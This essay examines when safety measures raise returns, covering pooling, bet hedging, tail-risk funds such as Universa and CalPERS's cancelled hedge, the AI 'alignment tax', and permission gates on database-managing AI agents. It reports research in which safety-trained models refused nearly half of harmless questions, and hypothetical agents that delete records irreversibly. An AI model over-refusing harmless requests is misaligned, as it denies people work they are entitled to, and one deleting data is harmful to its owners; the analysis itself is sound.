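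A ruined robot is only an expense for this owner. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, replacement makes the wrecked state "escapable".

This works only while the owner can pay. Suppose an owner has one robot and no savings, and another robot costs 4,000 points. The crowd has a 36% chance of destroying the robot before it has earned that much, which would put the owner out of business. The owner can avoid this by using the safe route until they have saved 4,000 points, and returning to it whenever their savings fall below that. This survival constraint protects the owner's ability to buy another robot rather than the robot itself, and in the long run the owner still earns close to 4.91 points per step.

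### Sharing wins and losses

People who bet their own money can get similar protection by pooling it. Take the coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth or takes 40% of it, and suppose everyone stakes everything. A player alone loses 5.1% per round in the long run. If two players each flip their own coin and split the total equally after every round, both multiply their wealth by 1.5 a quarter of the time, by 1.05 half the time and by 0.6 a quarter of the time. Their long-run growth factor is

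1.5^0.25 × 1.05^0.5 × 0.6^0.25 = 0.998,

which is a loss of only 0.2% per round. With three players, their wealth grows.

| Players sharing equally | Long-run growth per round | $100 after 100 rounds at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | $0.52 |
| 2 | −0.2% | $82 |
| 3 | 1.6% | $480 |
| 10 | 4.0% | $5,120 |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | $13,150 |

Sharing doesn't change anyone's expected wealth, which is $13,150 in every row. It brings the typical result closer to the expected one. Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, give a general formula for bets that multiply wealth by a or b. The growth rate of N players who share is the average of

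ln((ka + (N − k)b) / N)

over the possible numbers of wins, k. In their own example, players either double their money or lose two thirds of it, and three is again the smallest group that grows.

Pooling also changes which limits are useful. A 25% cap on stakes protects a lone player who would otherwise stake everything, but it lowers growth from 1.6% to 1.0% for three such players who share, because the best stake for a group of three is about 73%. Yaari and Solomon find that, for an even-money bet that wins 55% of the time, a lone player's wealth shrinks at any stake above about 20%, while a group of about ten can stake almost everything and its wealth still grows.

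The arrangement is most fragile just after a round, when the winners have to pay. If two players out of three win, sharing leaves each winner with 1.2 times their previous wealth instead of 1.5. A winner who kept the money and played on alone at full stake would have 25% more expected wealth than one who stayed, however long they played. But by the fourth round, they would typically have less than if they had stayed. A winner who left and cut their stake to 25% would typically stay ahead for about 23 rounds, so a short-sighted player may well be tempted to leave.

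Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, at first assume that members can't leave. They then suggest that a group could protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone who has broken the pact. This threat works against people who care about long-run growth and can't easily find another group.

In their model, wealth grows at an average rate μ, with random fluctuations of size σ, and each of N similar members who share equally grows at a rate of

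μ − σ²/(2N).

With μ at 15% and σ² at 0.2, someone alone grows at 5% and each member of a pair at 10%. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, work out when a faster grower gains by sharing with a slower one. With these numbers, the faster grower gains by sharing with any equally volatile partner whose μ is above 5%, including some whose wealth would shrink alone.

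Armstrong (2026) builds the freedom to leave into the model in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*. Members may sign any contracts, provided everyone stays solvent and no group of members in the same state could do better by breaking its contracts and working together. Armstrong proves that as the number of members grows, these conditions determine how well off each member can be, and that one-period contracts are enough to achieve it. One example is a tontine, in which surviving members share the money of those who die.

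The members in Armstrong's theorem maximise utility rather than growth, so the case for pooling doesn't depend on ergodicity economics. The theorem assumes a finite horizon and members who don't care how others fare. It also applies only in the limit of a very large group, so it doesn't show that three gamblers would stay together.

### Copies that fail together

All these gains come from members having different luck. If one flip decides everyone's result, players who share at full stake still lose 5.1% per round, however many they are. If the players share a common flip in some rounds and flip separately in the others, a group of three grows only if fewer than 23% of rounds have a common flip. Even a group of unlimited size needs fewer than 48%.

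Peters and Adamou's model gives a similar result. If the fluctuations of any two members have a correlation of ρ, each member grows at a rate of

μ − (σ²/2) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

At a correlation of 1, pooling doesn't raise growth. At 0.5, with the same μ and σ² as before, a pool of any size can't grow faster than 10%, the rate two independent members reach by pooling. Armstrong's theorem likewise assumes that members face separate risks and can insure against any common ones.

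Running the same policy on every copy isn't harmful in itself. If 100 robots go through different crowds and each has a separate 1% risk of being wrecked, the fleet loses an average of one robot per round of trips, and the chance of losing more than 10 in one round is below one in 100 million. Suppose instead that a fault in their shared software has a 1% chance in each round of wrecking them all. The average loss is still one robot per round, but eventually the whole fleet will be wrecked at once, and an owner who can afford only 10 new robots will be left with a tenth of it. A rule that kept some robots on the safe route would lower the owner's return in the first case, but could save most of the business in the second if it kept those robots clear of the fault.

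### Owners who can lose only their stake

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they put in but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose an owner puts 20 into a company, and the company borrows 80 from a lender who will accept any terms that return 80 on average. The company can choose a safe project that turns 100 into 110, or a risky one that turns it into either 160 or 40 with equal probability.

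| Agreed repayment | Project | Owner's average | Lender's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Safe | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| 80 | Risky | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 120 | Risky | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Once the lender has agreed to a repayment of 80, the owner prefers the risky project, although it is worth less in total, because the lender loses half of the 80 owed if it fails. Banning the risky project would lower the owner's return from 40 to 30 and raise the total from 100 to 110. If failure also cost bystanders 30, the risky project's total value would fall by 15, but the owner would still prefer it.

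A lender who foresees this will ask for 120, because a loan for the risky project returns 80 on average only at that price. The safe project would then leave the owner with nothing, so the owner takes the risky one and gets 20. If the owner can credibly promise to avoid the risky project, the lender will accept 80 and the owner gets 30. A ban on the risky project therefore raises the owner's return if it comes before the loan but lowers it if it comes after.

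The promise has to be hard to break, since the owner would gain 10 by breaking it once the money arrived. The promise matters less when owners have more of their own money at stake. In this example, an owner who borrowed less than 60 would choose the safe project without any promise.

The owner's incentive resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found near a shutdown threshold. They note that this incentive can also arise when someone checks the threshold only at intervals, so a lender who relies on a loss limit has reason to check it often.

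Accepting a limit on risk can also make others willing to pool with you. Suppose two people in Peters and Adamou's model share their wealth, and it grows at 10%. A third person with separate risks has a higher expected return (μ) of 25%, but a variance (σ²) of 1.2. Letting this person in at full risk would lower the pair's growth to 9.4%, so they should refuse. If the newcomer agrees to cut their stakes by 40%, μ falls to 15% and σ² to 0.43, and the wealth of all three grows at 10.4%. Alone, the newcomer's wealth could grow at no more than 2.6%, even with the best stake.

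### What selection favours

Biologists study a similar conflict between individuals and their lineages. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) defines bet hedging as a strategy that lowers a genotype's average number of offspring but raises the geometric mean, which determines the genotype's growth over many generations. The paper distinguishes bet hedging from insurance, which raises the average, as when a small bird stores extra fat in case the night is unusually cold.

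Seeds that wait in the soil are the standard example of bet hedging. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, review a classic model in which a seed that germinates produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives the year with probability V. If a share p of years are good and a share q of the seeds germinate each year, the lineage grows at a rate of

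p ln((1 − q)V + qY) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)V),

which is highest when q = (pY − V)/(Y − V), provided that this is above zero.

With Y = 4, V = 0.9 and good years half the time, a germinating seed leaves two seeds on average, while a dormant one leaves 0.9. Germinating is therefore better for any single seed, but a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first bad year. If 35% of the seeds germinate each year, the lineage grows by 7.8% a year in the long run. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that field studies have clearly demonstrated this kind of bet hedging in desert plants.

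Hedging helps a lineage only if the same chance events affect all its members. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives an example in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The weather has a 75% chance of being sunny and is otherwise rainy. A valley nest produces three offspring in sun and none in rain, and a plateau nest does the reverse. If all the animals have the same weather, a lineage that always nests in the valley dies out at the first rain. The most successful lineage nests there 75% of the time, and its long-run growth factor is 1.71 per generation. If the weather is independent for each animal, the lineage that always nests in the valley grows by a factor of 2.25 per generation, and the mixed one by only 1.88.

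A higher geometric mean doesn't guarantee a better chance of survival. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) compares simulated populations of 100 whose numbers tended to shrink. Each generation, the growth factor was either 0.8 or 0.75 in one case, and either 0.5 or 1.2 in the other. Both pairs have the same geometric mean, but after about 15 generations more of the populations with the more variable factor were still alive. Slightly raising the steadier population's geometric mean didn't necessarily reverse this. As with bold play at bad odds, a declining population may need some very good years to survive, although all of these populations die out eventually.

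Markets also select for growth. If two investors start with equal wealth, and one bets 25% of their wealth on the coin each round while the other bets 10%, the first will typically own 90% of their combined wealth after 1,000 rounds. But if the first also spends 0.3% of their wealth every round, the second eventually overtakes them, much as payouts to owners eventually ruin Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firms.

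Samuelson's argument implies that the investors who end up with most of the wealth didn't necessarily make the best choices for themselves. For that reason, *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* calls the geometric mean a more compelling standard in population biology than in investing.

### Looking only at survivors

Judging a policy only by the agents that survived it can make recklessness look good. Suppose 1,000 robots take the direct route for 2,500 steps and another 1,000 take the safe one, with no replacements. About 81 of the first group will survive, each with 22,500 points, compared with 10,000 for each robot on the safe route. Including the wrecked robots, the average on the direct route is only about 8,190.

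The same mistake can also make caution look better than it is. Suppose an owner pays 1,000 points for each new robot and sends half of the fleet on the direct route through the crowd and the other half on the safe route. After 10,000 steps, nearly every robot still working from the original fleet will have taken the safe route. Someone studying the oldest robots would conclude that the safe route was best, although each place on the direct route had earned the owner almost twice as much.

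Counting everyone from the start doesn't help if the disaster hasn't happened yet. In a simulated run by Brennan and Lo, it stayed sunny for 13 generations, which had a 2.4% chance. By then the lineage that always nested in the valley had 15.9 million members, about 500 times as many as the one that nested there 75% of the time. It rained in the next generation and the larger lineage died out, while the other had 174 million members by generation 25. An observer in generation 13 could have counted every animal and still picked the wrong lineage, unless they also knew how often it rained.

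## "Safety pays" as a sales argument

Sellers of a safety mechanism often claim that it will make the buyer richer as well as safer. This can be true, because a rule against ruin raises the return of an agent that would otherwise take too much risk, but the claim depends on five premises.

1. Without the mechanism, the buyer could be ruined.
2. The mechanism prevents that ruin or makes it much less likely.
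3. The buyer would bear the loss.
4. The buyer would not have avoided the ruin anyway.
5. The mechanism costs less than it saves.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent deletes records nobody can restore, which would cost $5 million. The company can install a permission gate, which makes the agent wait for a person to approve each deletion. The gate lowers the risk to 0.2% and costs $40,000 a year in staff time and delays. On average, the company gains

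0.018 × $5,000,000 − $40,000 = $50,000

a year. In the table, each row after the first weakens one premise and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Company's average gain per year |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| The risk is only 0.5% without the gate and 0.05% with it | −$17,500 |
| Staff approve most requests unread, so the gate stops only 30% of the disasters | −$10,000 |
| Customers bear 60% of the loss | −$4,000 |
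| The company would otherwise have restricted the agent's access, for a risk of 0.3% | −$35,000 |
| The gate slows the agent so much that it costs $120,000 | −$30,000 |

These figures are expected values. If losing $5 million would bankrupt the company, an owner who wanted steady growth would pay more than $90,000 for the gate, for the same reason that insurance can raise growth while lowering expected wealth. An owner of many such companies would have less reason to pay the extra.

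### A hedge that is supposed to raise growth

Tail-risk funds sell protection against stock-market crashes. They typically buy put options, contracts that pay out if prices fall below a set level before a set date. Most of these options expire worthless, so the funds lose money in most years, but they can make a great deal in a crash.

Mark Spitznagel founded Universa Investments, one of the best-known tail-risk firms, in 2007. Its scientific adviser, Nassim Taleb, argues for treating total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a real risk of it. In *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal* (2017), Spitznagel argues that protection is effective only if it raises the compound growth of the whole portfolio. He calls the gap between a portfolio's average return and its compound growth the "volatility tax", and thinks a good hedge should reduce this tax by more than the hedge costs.

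He tested three idealised investments by adding each to a portfolio of American shares over 20 years. "Insurance" returned 900% in any year when shares fell by more than 15%, and lost everything in every other year. "Alpha" earned 5% to 20% a year, doing best in crashes. The "store of value" earned 2% a year after inflation.

| Addition to the portfolio | Its own average return | Change in the portfolio's yearly growth |
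|---|---|---|
| 10% in the store of value | about 4% | −0.17 points |
| 10% in alpha | 7% | +0.18 points |
| 3% in insurance | 0% | +0.67 points |

The investment with the lowest average return raised growth the most. A simpler example gives almost the same result. Shares that lose 30% one year in ten and gain 12% in the others grow by 6.9% a year. With 3% of the money in the insurance, the portfolio loses 2.1% in the crash year and gains 8.6% in the others, so it grows by 7.5% a year.

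These results depend on a generous price for the insurance. In *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (2017), Spitznagel chose the crash payoff so that the insurance would average exactly 0% over each period he tested, whereas real option sellers usually want a profit. But he also found that the payoff could fall from ten times the stake to about eight before the hedge stopped raising growth in every period. In the simpler example, the hedge also breaks even at a payoff of about eight times the stake, even though the insurance then loses 19% a year on average. Showing that put options lose money is therefore not enough to refute him.

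The frequency of crashes matters as much as the price. At a tenfold payoff, the hedge in the simpler example raises growth only if crashes come more often than about once in 12 years. If they come once in 20 years, it lowers growth by 1.3 percentage points a year. Spitznagel's 20 years contained two crash years, though he reports similar results for the past 100 years.

A 30% fall also doesn't ruin an investor who can wait for prices to recover, though it can ruin one who has borrowed or who must sell shares at the bottom to pay pensions. For everyone else, the first premise fails, and the hedge has to pay for itself by reducing ordinary losses.

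### A return of 3,612% in one month

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 12.4% in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020) reported that Universa made 3,612% that month. Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* later explained that this was a return only on the capital needed to hold the options. Universa's stated assets of roughly $6 billion were the value of the shares its clients wanted to protect, and a 3,612% return on that amount would have been about $217 billion.

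According to Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night*, Universa also told clients that a portfolio with 3.33% in its strategy and the rest in the index gained 0.4% in March. The shares lowered the portfolio's return by 12.0 percentage points, so the hedge must have added 12.4. A return of 3,612% on the full 3.33% would have added 120 points. If both figures describe the same hedge, Universa earned the 3,612% on only about 0.34% of the portfolio. Clients would still have valued the hedge, but the benefit that mattered to them was the difference between the portfolio's 0.4% gain and the index's 12.4% loss.

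Universa's chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, explained the firm's unusual measure to Bloomberg with the example of a client who protects $1 billion of shares with $5 million. A 4,000% return turns the $5 million into $205 million, and the client takes out $200 million. If the hedge then loses the remaining $5 million, the client has still made $195 million, but a standard calculation that assumed the client left all the money in would show a loss of $5 million. However, a return on one month's premium leaves out the premiums that clients paid in earlier years.

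The long-run record is better evidence. In January 2023, Universa told clients that a portfolio with 2% in the firm's strategy and 98% in the index would have grown by 11.8% a year over the 15 years since the firm began, compared with 9.6% for the index alone. At those rates, $100 would have grown to $533 with the hedge and $396 without it. If ordinary clients did as well, the hedge easily paid for itself.

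These results call for caution. The calculation assumes that the client adds money to the hedge after every losing quarter and moves the gains into shares after every winning one. Universa also tailors its hedges. Spitznagel described the hedge's contribution as equal to that of an annuity paying 114% a year, but another letter that Bloomberg saw gave 79%. The record starts just before the worst of the 2008 crash and leaves out Empirica, an earlier tail-risk fund that Spitznagel and Taleb started in 1999 and that lasted about six years.

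The average tail-risk fund has done much worse. Wu, an investment manager, found that an index of these funds gained 57% in the first quarter of 2020 but cost investors about 3.4% a year over the long run. *CBOE Eurekahedge Tail Risk Hedge Fund Index* (2020) covers the same index from the end of 2007 to August 2020. It puts the cost at 2.65% a year and finds that investors who moved 5% of their stock holdings into these funds ended up no richer.

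Universa made a similar comparison for March 2020 in its letter. With 3.33% in the average tail-risk fund, a portfolio would have lost 11.4%, hardly better than the index. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other funds, because some of them hold mostly safe assets and so need a larger share of the portfolio. Still, a buyer can't assume that any fund with "tail risk" in its name will prevent a large loss.

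### A pension fund cancels its hedge

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, hired Universa and another firm, LongTail Alpha, in August 2017. According to Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind*, the two firms protected about $5 billion of its assets. CalPERS decided to end the programme in October 2019, and Universa had closed its positions by January 2020. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020) reported that those positions would have paid more than $1 billion in the crash. CalPERS kept the LongTail hedge until the end of March and made several hundred million dollars from it.

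Whether this was a costly mistake depends on what the hedge cost in calm years. In Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*, the fund's chief investment officer, Ben Meng, put the cost at 3% to 5% a year of the amount protected. Yarckin said Universa's hedge had cost only 1% to 1.5%. On $5 billion, Meng's figures come to $150–250 million a year and Yarckin's to $50–75 million. A payout of $1 billion would cover roughly four to seven years of premiums by Meng's figures and 13 to 20 by Yarckin's. By Meng's figures, the hedge would lose money on average unless crashes like this one came unusually often.

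Meng also argued that CalPERS had protected itself by moving money into long-term government bonds and less volatile shares, which he said offset $11 billion of losses. If he was right, the fourth premise was at least partly false, because the buyer would have avoided some of the loss without the hedge. Taleb replied that the same strategy would have cost CalPERS $30 billion in earlier years.

The missed payout was also small for a fund of this size. At one point CalPERS was down $67 billion, and $1 billion would have covered 1.5% of that. Meng questioned whether the options market was big enough to protect much more than $10 billion of the fund's shares.

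Meng warned against "resulting bias", which means judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. This is a fair defence of cancelling the hedge, but the warning also applies to treating March 2020 as proof that the hedge was worth buying. Universa was right that the hedge should not have been judged as just another investment. People familiar with the programme told Institutional Investor that CalPERS had compared it with the fund's general benchmark. A hedge that is meant to lose money in good years will nearly always fail that test, even if it raises the growth of the whole fund.

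### Compared with simply owning fewer shares

An investor who fears a crash can sell some shares and hold cash or bonds. MSCI's *Did hedging tail risk pay off?* (2020) simulated this strategy alongside portfolios that continuously bought put options.

| Portfolio | Average return per year | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 8.3% | 50.6% |
| 70% shares, 30% government bonds | 8.2% | 33.9% |
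| 70% shares, 30% cash | 6.1% | 38.0% |
| Shares plus puts that pay after a 10% fall | 5.4% | 43.4% |
| Shares plus puts that pay after a 20% fall | 6.3% | 46.7% |

Holding 30% in cash reduced the largest fall more than either put strategy did. The 20% puts had a slightly higher average return than the cash portfolio, but their returns varied more. If MSCI's figures are simple averages, subtracting half the variance gives growth of about 5.1% for the 20% puts and 5.5% for the cash portfolio. Bonds did best, but they rose in these crashes and may not rise in the next one.

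The investment firm AQR Capital Management is the best-known critic of tail-risk hedging. The investment blog The Irrelevant Investor quotes AQR's finding that put options lost money in every decade of about 35 years of data, despite several crashes. *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return*, by Potter, Peterseil and Galouchko, reports AQR's finding that puts did better than other strategies in short crashes but, because of their cost, did worse in bad periods lasting more than about three years.

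*Rebuffed*, a newer AQR article by Villalon, examines 99 funds that use options to limit losses, from January 2020 to January 2025. All earned less than the index, though 86% had a smaller worst fall. Villalon then compared each fund with a mix of shares and short-term government debt that had the same average exposure to the market. Against this fairer baseline, 81% of the funds had a larger worst fall, and more than two thirds had both lower returns and more risk.

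This is partly because an option covers only a fall of a certain size within a certain period. Villalon gives the example of an investor who each month buys puts that pay only if the market drops more than 5% that month. If it drops 4% this month and 4% the next, the investor loses almost 8% and the options pay nothing. Most tail-risk strategies also paid little in 2022, when prices fell slowly. Universa says it aims to pay out only in the worst crashes.

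None of these studies tested the portfolio that Universa recommends, and AQR has its own products to sell. Its paper *Tail Risk Hedging* favours trend-following, a strategy AQR is known for. The evidence against tail-risk hedging in general is strong, but it doesn't rule out that one skilful firm has made it profitable. A buyer would need a way to identify such a firm in advance.

### The alignment tax

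In AI, the debate about whether safety pays has mostly been about the "alignment tax". LessWrong's *alignment tax* defines this as the developer time, computing power or performance lost by making sure that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, instead of building an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Later researchers have mostly measured one part of the tax, the ability that a model loses through safety training.

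In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in models trained to reason step by step. They further trained a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one short and direct and the other with long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

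| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe, but it then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. The reasoned refusals lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The size of that loss is also uncertain, because one of the three tests has just 30 problems and the model's score on it fell by three.

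Safety training can also reduce a model's accuracy without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on the reasoned refusals, its accuracy on the science test fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model lost only 1 point of accuracy, which they suggest was because the training examples came from a closely related model.

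Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that, during safety training, freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier methods had reduced the loss but left a slight one.

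Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, say that their method effectively eliminates it. They train the model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate the change s that would most improve safety and the change r that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they replace s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r,

which removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. This protects reasoning only approximately, and only on tasks like those in the training data.

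Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed. They rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest of three models and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the largest, and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the middle one. Some individual test scores changed more, such as the middle model's score on one coding test, which fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On three sets of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, the middle model's average refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless questions lowered the rate to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The reasoning scores seem to come from the version with the 47.7% refusal rate, because its safety results are identical. Sun and colleagues count only lost reasoning ability as a safety tax, so a model could refuse half of these questions and still have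 no safety tax.

How much these refusals matter depends on the customer. If 1% of a customer's requests look dangerous in this way, the increase from 4.7% to 22.3% means refusing about two more requests in every thousand. For a security firm where half the requests look dangerous, it means about 90 more in every thousand.

### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* questions the old prediction that safe AI must be less capable than unsafe AI. It reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and aligning it are mutually exclusive goals. The survey shows what researchers expect, but it doesn't measure how alignment affects capability.

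Some definitions of the safety tax rule out a negative value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Sun and colleagues count any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero.

Testing for a negative tax also requires the right baseline. Two of the three models in Sun and colleagues' main comparison improved slightly after safety training, but that training included extra practice in mathematics and coding, which the original models didn't get. A fair comparison would use a model that got the same practice without the safety training. The safety-trained model might still do better, just as a safety limit can help an agent find a good policy, but that would mean the ordinary training had missed something.

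Even a perfect measurement of the alignment tax would address only the fifth premise, and only the part about performance lost to safety. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon mainly protects people other than the customer. The reasoning tests don't measure that benefit or any lawsuit the developer avoids. But if the tax really is close to zero, the seller hardly needs to show that safety pays, since a developer can protect others with almost no loss of performance.

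### Limits on what an agent may do

Refusal training also does little to stop an agent from deleting a database by mistake. Developers can guard against that by limiting the agent's tools. The abstract of AI Council's conference talk *Lessons From RL Systems That Looked Fine Until They Didn't* argues, without giving figures, that penalties alone fail to enforce hard limits and that training agents inside strict boundaries makes them more stable over long periods.

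How such a limit affects task success depends on whether the damage is reversible. Suppose an agent has 1,000 jobs to do and succeeds at 80% of those it is allowed to finish. A tenth of the jobs require deleting something. On each job, the agent also has a one-in-500 chance of deleting the whole database.

| Rule | Expected successes if the data is lost for good | Expected successes if a backup exists |
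|---|---|---|
| No limit | 346 | 792 |
| Ban on all deletions | 720 | 720 |

Without a backup, the first disaster ends all the remaining work, so the ban more than doubles the number of successes. The ban lowers the total when there is a backup, because the agent then loses only the time it takes to restore the data after each disaster (five jobs in the table). A benchmark that gives the agent a fresh copy of the database for each job would show a success rate of about 80% without the ban and 72% with it, even where the ban was essential.

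A permission gate could do better than either rule. If staff approved every necessary deletion and stopped every mistaken one, the agent would succeed at about 800 jobs, but it would interrupt them at least 100 times. Much of that benefit would disappear if staff got used to approving everything.

### Ways to make a mechanism look profitable

A seller can easily make a safety mechanism look good by comparing it with a reckless alternative. For example, they might compare an agent behind a permission gate with one that has full control of the company's systems. A careful company would never have given an agent that much control, so the gate is worth less to it than the comparison suggests.

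A seller can also choose a period that makes the hedge look good. In the simpler hedging example, the hedge appears to add more than 4 points of growth a year over five years with one crash, but only about 0.7 points over ten years with one crash. Over any period without a crash, it looks like a waste of money. Critics can make it look bad by choosing a period that ends just before a crash.

Customers who gave up on a hedge don't appear in its success stories. A buyer who pays for a hedge for ten years and cancels it before the crash, as CalPERS nearly did on a smaller scale, gets no payout.

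A safety product can protect an AI agent from ruin without protecting the buyer. A company that can replace a crashed copy of its agent in seconds gains little from preventing crashes, but losing the database that all the copies use could end the business. A seller may cite the risk of losing the database to sell a product that prevents crashes.

The mechanism may also not cover the danger the seller uses to justify it. A gate on deletions doesn't stop the agent from overwriting the records or emailing them to a stranger. The buyer should ask which kinds of ruin would get past the mechanism, and how likely those are compared with the ones it stops.

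### When other people bear the harm

When customers bear 60% of the loss from a deleted database, the permission gate loses the company a net $4,000 a year on average, but it saves the company and its customers a combined $50,000. Preventing harm to customers is a good reason to install the gate, and the company doesn't need to pretend that it will profit.

A company that installs a safeguard only because it is profitable has reason to remove it when the profit disappears. Suppose the company bears the whole loss and installs the gate to gain $50,000 a year. It then buys insurance against data loss at a price that is the same with or without a gate. The gate now saves the company nothing and costs it $40,000, although the danger to the records is unchanged.

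The profit motive can also lead to too little safety. For $20,000 a year, a second reviewer might lower the risk of losing the database from 0.2% to 0.05%. This prevents only $7,500 of the company's own losses on average, so the company has no financial reason to hire the reviewer. But if a lost database would also cost outsiders $15 million, the reviewer prevents $30,000 of harm in total and is worth hiring.

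The best defense of the "safety pays" argument is that self-interest gets safeguards adopted. A manager who doubts that customers are in danger, or doesn't care, will still install a safeguard that saves the company money. Companies can act on this reason without waiting for a law or an agreement about what they owe others.

Governments can also change what is profitable. If the law makes the company compensate its customers in full, the gate is again worth $50,000 a year to it. If the law instead makes the developer that sold the agent liable, the developer has a reason to build the gate into the product.

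Liability works only if the company can pay. A company with $2 million can lose only 40% of the cost of a $5 million disaster, so the gate again leaves it $4,000 a year worse off. Compulsory insurance can solve this if insurers check the safeguards, since a fair premium would be $90,000 lower with the gate. Where the harm would be too large for anyone to insure, or too hard to trace to one company, regulators may have to require the safeguard directly.

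### What an honest claim must state

An honest seller should state whose return the mechanism raises, how they measure it, and what they assume the buyer would do without it. They should give the chance of ruin with and without the mechanism and explain how they estimated it. They should also give the mechanism's cost in ordinary years, the kinds of loss it doesn't cover, and the results of customers who stopped using it. If the main benefit goes to other people, they should say so.

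Some sellers already do part of this. In a description published by Pensions & Investments, the fund manager Cambria warns that it expects its tail-risk fund to lose money in most years when markets rise.

An honest claim for the hedge in the simpler example might read: "If you put 3% of your shares into this hedge and renew it every year, your portfolio will grow about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than with shares alone, as long as a 30% crash comes once in ten years and the hedge then pays ten times its cost. If crashes come once in 20 years, the portfolio will grow 1.3 points a year slower. In a year without a crash, the hedge will cost you about 3.4 points. It may pay nothing if prices fall slowly, and if you cancel it before a crash, you will have paid for nothing."
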